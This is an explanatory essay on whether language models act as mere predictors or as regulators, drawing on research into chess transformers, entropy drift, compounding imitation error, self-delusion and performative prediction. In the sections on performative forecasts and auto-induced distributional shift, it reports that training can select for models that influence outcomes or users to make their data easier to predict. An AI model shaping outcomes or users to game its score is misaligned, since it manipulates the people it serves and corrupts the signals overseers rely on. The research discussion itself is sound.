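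*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) compared how well 306 adults and six language models worked out which of four objects switched on a machine. When the machine needed several objects at once, 69% of people who ran their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched somebody else's tests. The figure was 12% for people who proposed tests but saw the results of another person's tests instead. GPT-5 found both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 such trials, and the weakest model did so in one. The models' training went beyond text prediction, so their scores do not show how much of their skill came from predicting text.

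### Predicting chess players

Chess is a cleaner test of what a predictor learns from the people it predicts, because ratings measure the players' skill and chess engines can evaluate each move. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained transformers to predict the next character in the records of 16 million online games. A linear probe could identify the contents of each square from the larger network's activity with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network. When Karvonen erased a piece from this representation of the board, 92% of the network's moves were legal on the altered board, up from 41% before the change, so the network was using the representation to choose moves.

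A second probe could tell games by weak players (rated below 1550) from games by strong ones (above 2050) 90.5% of the time. A program built only to win would have little use for this distinction, but a predictor needs it because the two groups make different moves. The network's estimate of skill also affected its play. It beat the lowest level of the engine Stockfish in 69.6% of games from the normal starting position, but in only 16.7% when the game began with 20 random moves. Karvonen suggests that the random moves looked like weak play, so the network predicted weak moves. Adding a "high skill" direction to the network's activity raised its win rate in the randomized games to 43.2%, which supports this explanation.

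In *Playing Dumb* (November 2026), Jiao, Eilender and colleagues examined what happens to a network's chess knowledge when it predicts weak play. They studied Maia-2, which takes a position and the players' ratings and predicts the move a person would make. They collected over a million positions where it predicted a blunder at the lowest rating and the best move at higher ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, were about 96% accurate whatever the rating. Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the output layer to choose the best move. On new positions, the model's accuracy at ratings below 1200 rose from 14.4% to 82.8%.

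Most of the information needed for the better move was therefore present in the network while it was predicting the worse one. A good predictor of weak players should behave this way, since predicting the better move would have been less accurate. Maia-2 could already solve these positions at its highest setting, so the result doesn't extend to chess that it never learned. Its successor, Maia-3, receives the rating as a point on a straight line between a "weak" and a "strong" vector. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that moving along this line reorganizes the network's computation without changing any weights.

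Such a network can play like a person or like a champion, depending on whose moves it predicts. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) used one design for both purposes. Trained on human games, it became Maia-3, which predicts 57.1% of human moves correctly, the best result so far. Trained on games that the engine Leela Chess Zero played against itself, the same design raised Leela's rating by more than 100 points and helped it defeat Stockfish in tournaments. Both versions learned by prediction, but Leela's games already contained the results of its search for winning moves. *UniMaia* (2026) also reports that stronger human players are easier to predict because they play more consistently.

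A predictor can sometimes outplay everyone in its data. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained one network on chess games by players rated up to 1000 and another on games by players rated up to 1300, and both reached about 1500. The networks surpassed their players only when a program almost always chose the most probable move, which amounts to a majority vote among players whose mistakes differ. Zhang and colleagues prove that a program that instead draws moves at random according to the predicted probabilities cannot beat the best player in the data, assuming that all the players are equally likely to have supplied any given position. Under that assumption, the forecast with the lowest log loss averages the players' move probabilities, so its expected score is the average of theirs. A third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them even with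 the most probable moves, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity in its data.

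## Does a predictor become a regulator when its output is used?

When a trained language model generates text, each token it produces becomes part of the context for the next prediction, which creates a feedback loop. Pretraining does not train the model for this, because log loss never scores how the model's output affects later tokens.

To regulate an outcome, a system must respond to disturbances so that the outcome varies less than it otherwise would. A closed loop does not always do this. For example, a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker forms a closed loop, but the loop amplifies the sound into a howl.

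A perfect predictor would have nothing to correct, because its writing would have the same distribution as people's writing. Real models make errors, and they would be regulating something if the loop corrected those errors.

### Does the entropy stay level?

One thing a language model might hold steady is the entropy of its own writing. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, call a model entropy calibrated if this entropy equals the model's log loss on human text. In the earlier example of a coin that lands 1 with probability 0.7, a forecast of 0.9 is too confident, because its entropy is below its log loss. A forecast of 0.6 is not confident enough, with an entropy of 0.971 bits and a loss of 0.912. (A forecast of 0.5 gives 1 bit on both, so a calibrated model can still be wrong.)

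Cao and colleagues tested base models from four families, Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia, ranging from 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model received the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a short story or a solution to a programming problem, and wrote up to 1,024 tokens. The models' log loss stayed level or fell slightly over the course of the human texts, but the entropy per token kept rising as they generated their own. Text with too much entropy reads as incoherent, so a regulator of text quality would have to counteract this rise, and the loop in which a model reads its own output doesn't.

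Larger models drifted almost as much. If the gap between entropy and log loss changes in proportion to (model size)ᵇ, the exponent b measures how much scale helps:

| | Predicted b | Measured b, older families | Measured b, newer families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

Cutting the gap tenfold takes ten billion times as much data with an exponent of −0.10, and about a thousand times as much with an exponent of −0.33.

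The predictions come from a very simple model in which writing goes wrong when a network generates a token it saw only once in training, because the unfamiliar context disrupts what follows. Suppose the i-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α. After m training tokens, the chance of generating one that occurred only once is proportional to m^(1/α − 1). In ordinary text α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0 and the chance barely falls with more data, which keeps bringing in new rare tokens. In code α is about 1.5, so the chance falls faster. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that three datasets are too few to establish the relationship.

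People who run language models correct the drift from outside the model. They lower the temperature, which makes the program choose probable tokens more often, or they exclude improbable tokens. Cao and colleagues found that lower temperatures reduced the entropy but raised the log loss. Instruction tuning, a later stage of training, had the same two effects and left the largest models with too little entropy. Another method, Mirostat, adjusts the sampling during generation to keep the text about as surprising as the user wants. This makes Mirostat a regulator and the language model part of the system it regulates.

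Cao and colleagues also prove that, given a good enough way to predict future entropy, one could calibrate a model without raising its log loss. Their procedure, which is too slow to use, adjusts each candidate token's probability according to the entropy that would follow if the program chose it. The program would then be choosing tokens partly for their consequences, which ordinary forecasting doesn't involve.

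### How errors compound

Suppose a text repeats one binary digit throughout, and a predictor copies the last digit but gets it wrong 1% of the time. Given the correct text, it makes one mistake in 100 steps on average. Given its own output, it keeps repeating a wrong digit until another copying error restores the correct one. It is wrong at step t with probability (1 − 0.98ᵗ)/2, so it makes about 29 mistakes in 100 steps on average.

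This is compounding error, a long-standing problem in imitation learning. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates a worst-case bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. If an imitator errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, and the loss at each step is at most 1, then over T steps the imitator's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most εT². With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100, which guarantees nothing, since the total loss over 100 steps can't exceed 100 anyway. Still, the number of mistakes in the digit example does grow as εT² while ε is small.

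Ross and colleagues reduce the growth by consulting the expert. The imitator acts, the expert states the right act for each situation the imitator got into, and the imitator trains on these answers together with the earlier data. The main term of the bound is then uεT, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the imitator meets. The factor u is the most that one wrong act can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1, the figure for 100 steps falls from 100 to 1. If nobody can undo a mistake, u can be as large as T, and consulting the expert then doesn't reduce the growth.

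Pretraining has no such step, because the people who wrote the text were not there to correct the model's drafts. Records of very good regulators are especially unhelpful because they contain few recoveries from large errors, so a model that imitates them has little to copy after it makes one.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that imitation with log loss can avoid the quadratic growth even without an expert to consult. If the expert is deterministic, the imitator meets the same situations as the expert until it first chooses differently. Its extra penalty is at most the chance that it ever departs from the expert, multiplied by the largest possible penalty for a whole run. If that chance is 1% and the penalty is at most 1 per step, the extra penalty over 100 steps is at most 1. The older bound starts from an error rate per step, and a rate of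 1% allows a 63% chance of departing within 100 steps. Foster and colleagues instead bound the chance of departing at any point in the run. With log loss, this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, however long each demonstration is.

The result requires a network that can represent the expert exactly and uses the same parameters at every step, as transformers do. For experts who choose at random, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow as T² in the worst case, and writers are closer to this kind of expert. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall did not grow with task length. Results for generated language were similar but less clear.

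A network trained on the whole internet probably can't represent its source exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, proved that errors can compound again when this is so. Next-token training can choose a network whose squared distance from the truth, measured over whole texts, is about T times that of the best network available. No other loss that adds up a score for each token can avoid a factor of this order. A different kind of estimator can, but it is impractical to compute. The mismatch between network and source may contribute to the drift in entropy, along with the rare tokens.

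### Mistaking an act for evidence

Compounding error shrinks as forecasts improve. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes another error, called self-delusion, that even a perfect predictor makes.

In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box every time. A log records which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not how the expert knew. A perfect predictor of this log assigns a probability of 1/2 to the expert opening each box. Given the expert's choice, it then predicts the prize with certainty.

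When the predictor chooses the box itself, it picks one at random, reads that choice in the context and again forecasts the prize with certainty, although the true probability is 1/2. The choices in the log were evidence of where the prize was, and the predictor treats its own choice as evidence too because the context looks the same. This mistake matters when a real box supplies the next token. If the predictor also writes what is in the box, the text is still a plausible record of an expert at work.

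The remedy is to treat the model's own acts as interventions, which is the distinction between seeing and doing that applied to the caretaker's heating log. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the act and o the observation that follows. The two ways of updating are:

- act as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)
- act as intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a).

The second leaves out P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have acted this way. Before anyone opens the box there is no o, so the belief about θ and the forecast of a prize both stay at 1/2.

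Ortega and colleagues also simulated a choice among five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the imitator tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The probability that machine 3 is the best should fall from 1/5 to 1/13. An imitator that counts its own choice as evidence raises it to 1/3, because the choice multiplies the odds by 6 and the failure divides them by 3. In one simulated run, such an imitator chose machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although it won only five times. In three runs where the imitator treated its choices as interventions, it explored more and came to favour the best machine.

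Ortega and colleagues illustrate the effect in language models with an imagined conversation. A restaurant chatbot tells a customer that cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts the correction that the menu has tacos instead, and then offers cheeseburgers again when asked. They expect the effect to be negligible when observations clearly reveal the hidden fact, and serious when they are ambiguous.

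More recorded text would not fix self-delusion, because when the model acts differently from the recorded expert, the record does not show what would have followed. Ortega and colleagues' training method needs an expert who knows the hidden fact and can state the right act after the model has made its own choice. Ross and colleagues' method is similar, but an imitator that could predict the expert's acts exactly would gain little from it and would still suffer from self-delusion.

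### Forecasts that change later data

A model's output can also affect the data that developers use to train its successors. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions performative if they influence what they predict, as when a traffic forecast changes drivers' routes. One of the paper's examples is a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In a simplified version, the coin lands 1 with probability 0.6 + 0.2f, where f is the published forecast of the probability of 1.

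Suppose the first forecast is 0.5. The coin then lands 1 with probability 0.7, so retraining on the results gives a forecast of 0.7. The next two rounds give 0.74 and 0.748, and the forecasts settle at 0.75. At 0.75, the forecast is correct and retraining no longer changes it, a condition that Perdomo and colleagues call performative stability. The log loss is 0.811 bits.

A forecast of 0.8 would have a lower loss, 0.802 bits, even though it would be wrong, because the coin would land 1 with probability 0.76. Exaggerating lowers the loss by making the coin more predictable, which reduces the coin's entropy from 0.811 bits to 0.795. A forecaster that exaggerated for this reason would be choosing its acts to influence an outcome, as a regulator does.

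Retraining doesn't find the better-scoring forecast, because each round fits the new forecast to data that the old one produced. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to any online learning method whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight, showing that all such methods converge to performative stability.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) proves that when a forecast can affect the outcome, the forecast with the best expected score is, under fairly mild conditions, almost never accurate. In its example, a newspaper's forecast of a bank run affects whether readers withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate. Among these, a forecaster that maximizes its score has a reason to avoid 60%, where the outcome is least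 predictable. Repeated retraining also ends at 10% or 90%, depending on whether it starts below or above 60%, but only because small errors around 60% grow. A final forecast of 10% or 90% therefore doesn't show whether the process that produced it selects for predictable outcomes.

Accuracy can't show whether a predictor only anticipated an outcome or also influenced it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) constructs predictors that shape outcomes, yet no efficient test can distinguish their forecasts from the true outcomes.

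For language models, the slow loop runs through generated text that ends up in later training data. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses an ideal case in which every model learns its data perfectly. Suppose a fraction λ of each new training set comes from the latest model and the rest is fresh human text. The difference between the model's forecasts and the human probabilities is then multiplied by λ in every round. Even with 90% generated text, it falls to 1% of its initial size after 44 rounds. If developers instead keep all earlier data and add 10% fresh text each time, the difference shrinks only as t^(−0.1) over t rounds. With no fresh text the model doesn't change at all. Fresh human writing makes the correction, and the model's own output only slows it down. (Real training sets are finite, and other studies have found that repeated training on generated text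 can lose rare material.)

### When would training select for influence?

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish between whether an incentive exists and whether a training method acts on it. In their simplest test, a learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers that average zero. Guessing above 0.5 for the second number raises the loss in the current round but removes the randomness from the first number in the next round. A learner trained by ordinary gradient descent came to guess zero for both, so it did not act on the benefit to later rounds.

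The result often changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and repeatedly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Learners that happened to guess high made their later data easier to predict, so they scored well and the method copied them. Larger populations and more frequent copying made this more common. Moving the learners between copies of the environment largely prevented it, because a learner no longer benefited from its own influence. In a simulated news recommender, population-based training improved accuracy but also caused larger shifts in the users and their interests, and moving the learners did not work well as a remedy.

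Training therefore selects for influence when a model's output affects the data it is later scored on and the training method favours models that benefit from this. Neither condition holds for a single pretraining run on a fixed file. If developers retrain on a web full of generated text, the output affects later data, but each run still computes its gradients as if its data were fixed. Both conditions could hold if a company ran many variants, scored each on the behaviour of its own users and kept the best. Comparing all models on the same held-out text, as OpenAI did with its code, gives no advantage to a model that has influenced its users. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, treats action as a way to make one's predictions come true, but next-token training doesn't reward a base model for doing this.

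### Keeping a server's delay steady

An agent built around a language model can be a regulator in the plain sense. Suppose that it reads the measurements from a web server every minute and issues commands, and that its job is to keep the average delay near 20 milliseconds while the number of visitors changes. The load is D, the server is S, the commands are R and the delay is Z. Let each processor handle 100 requests a second, and let the average delay in seconds be

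Z = 1/(100R − load),

where R is the number of processors that the agent switches on and the load is in requests per second. With a load of 250, three processors give a delay of 1/50 of a second, which is 20 milliseconds. With 350 the agent needs four, and with 450 it needs five.

This case fits the framework at least as well as the example of the hunter and the pheasant. The agent's acts change the outcome, and it can read the load before it acts. If it always achieves the target, its command is a function of the load, R = (load + 50)/100. The 1970 proof doesn't cover an agent that reads only the delay, just as it doesn't cover a thermostat. Low entropy is still only part of the aim, since a delay that is always five seconds has zero entropy but misses the target.

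None of this depends on how well the language model predicts text. Suppose it learned from engineers' records in which the load was 250 in 99% of minutes and 350 in the rest, and the engineers always chose correctly. A model that ignores the load and gives "three processors" a probability of 0.99 and "four" a probability of 0.01 has a log loss of only 0.081 bits per command. If the program always issues the most probable command, the agent never switches on the fourth processor. Whenever the load is 350, 50 more requests arrive each second than the server can handle, and after a minute 3,000 are waiting.

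An agent can also regulate well but predict badly. If the engineers wrote "set processors to 4" and the agent writes "add one processor", the delay is the same, but a model that assigns its own wording a much higher probability than theirs will have a high loss on the engineers' records.

In a closed loop, an agent's errors can compound. The engineers added processors when they saw a surge on a screen, but the records may not include what the screen showed. An agent that adds a processor by chance could then take its own command as evidence of a surge and add more, unless frequent measurements correct it. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when commands are continuous settings, such as the exact share of requests to turn away, an imitator's errors can grow exponentially with time even if its error on the expert's own records is small. *Action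 Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) infers from this that a better learning procedure is not enough, and so studies changes in how the demonstrator collects data and how the imitator carries out its actions.

Developers could train the agent further by reinforcement learning on the resulting delays, which would reward regulation directly. However it is trained, they would need to test whether it regulates by running it under different loads, including surges larger than any in the records, and comparing the delays with those that occur when the number of processors stays fixed.
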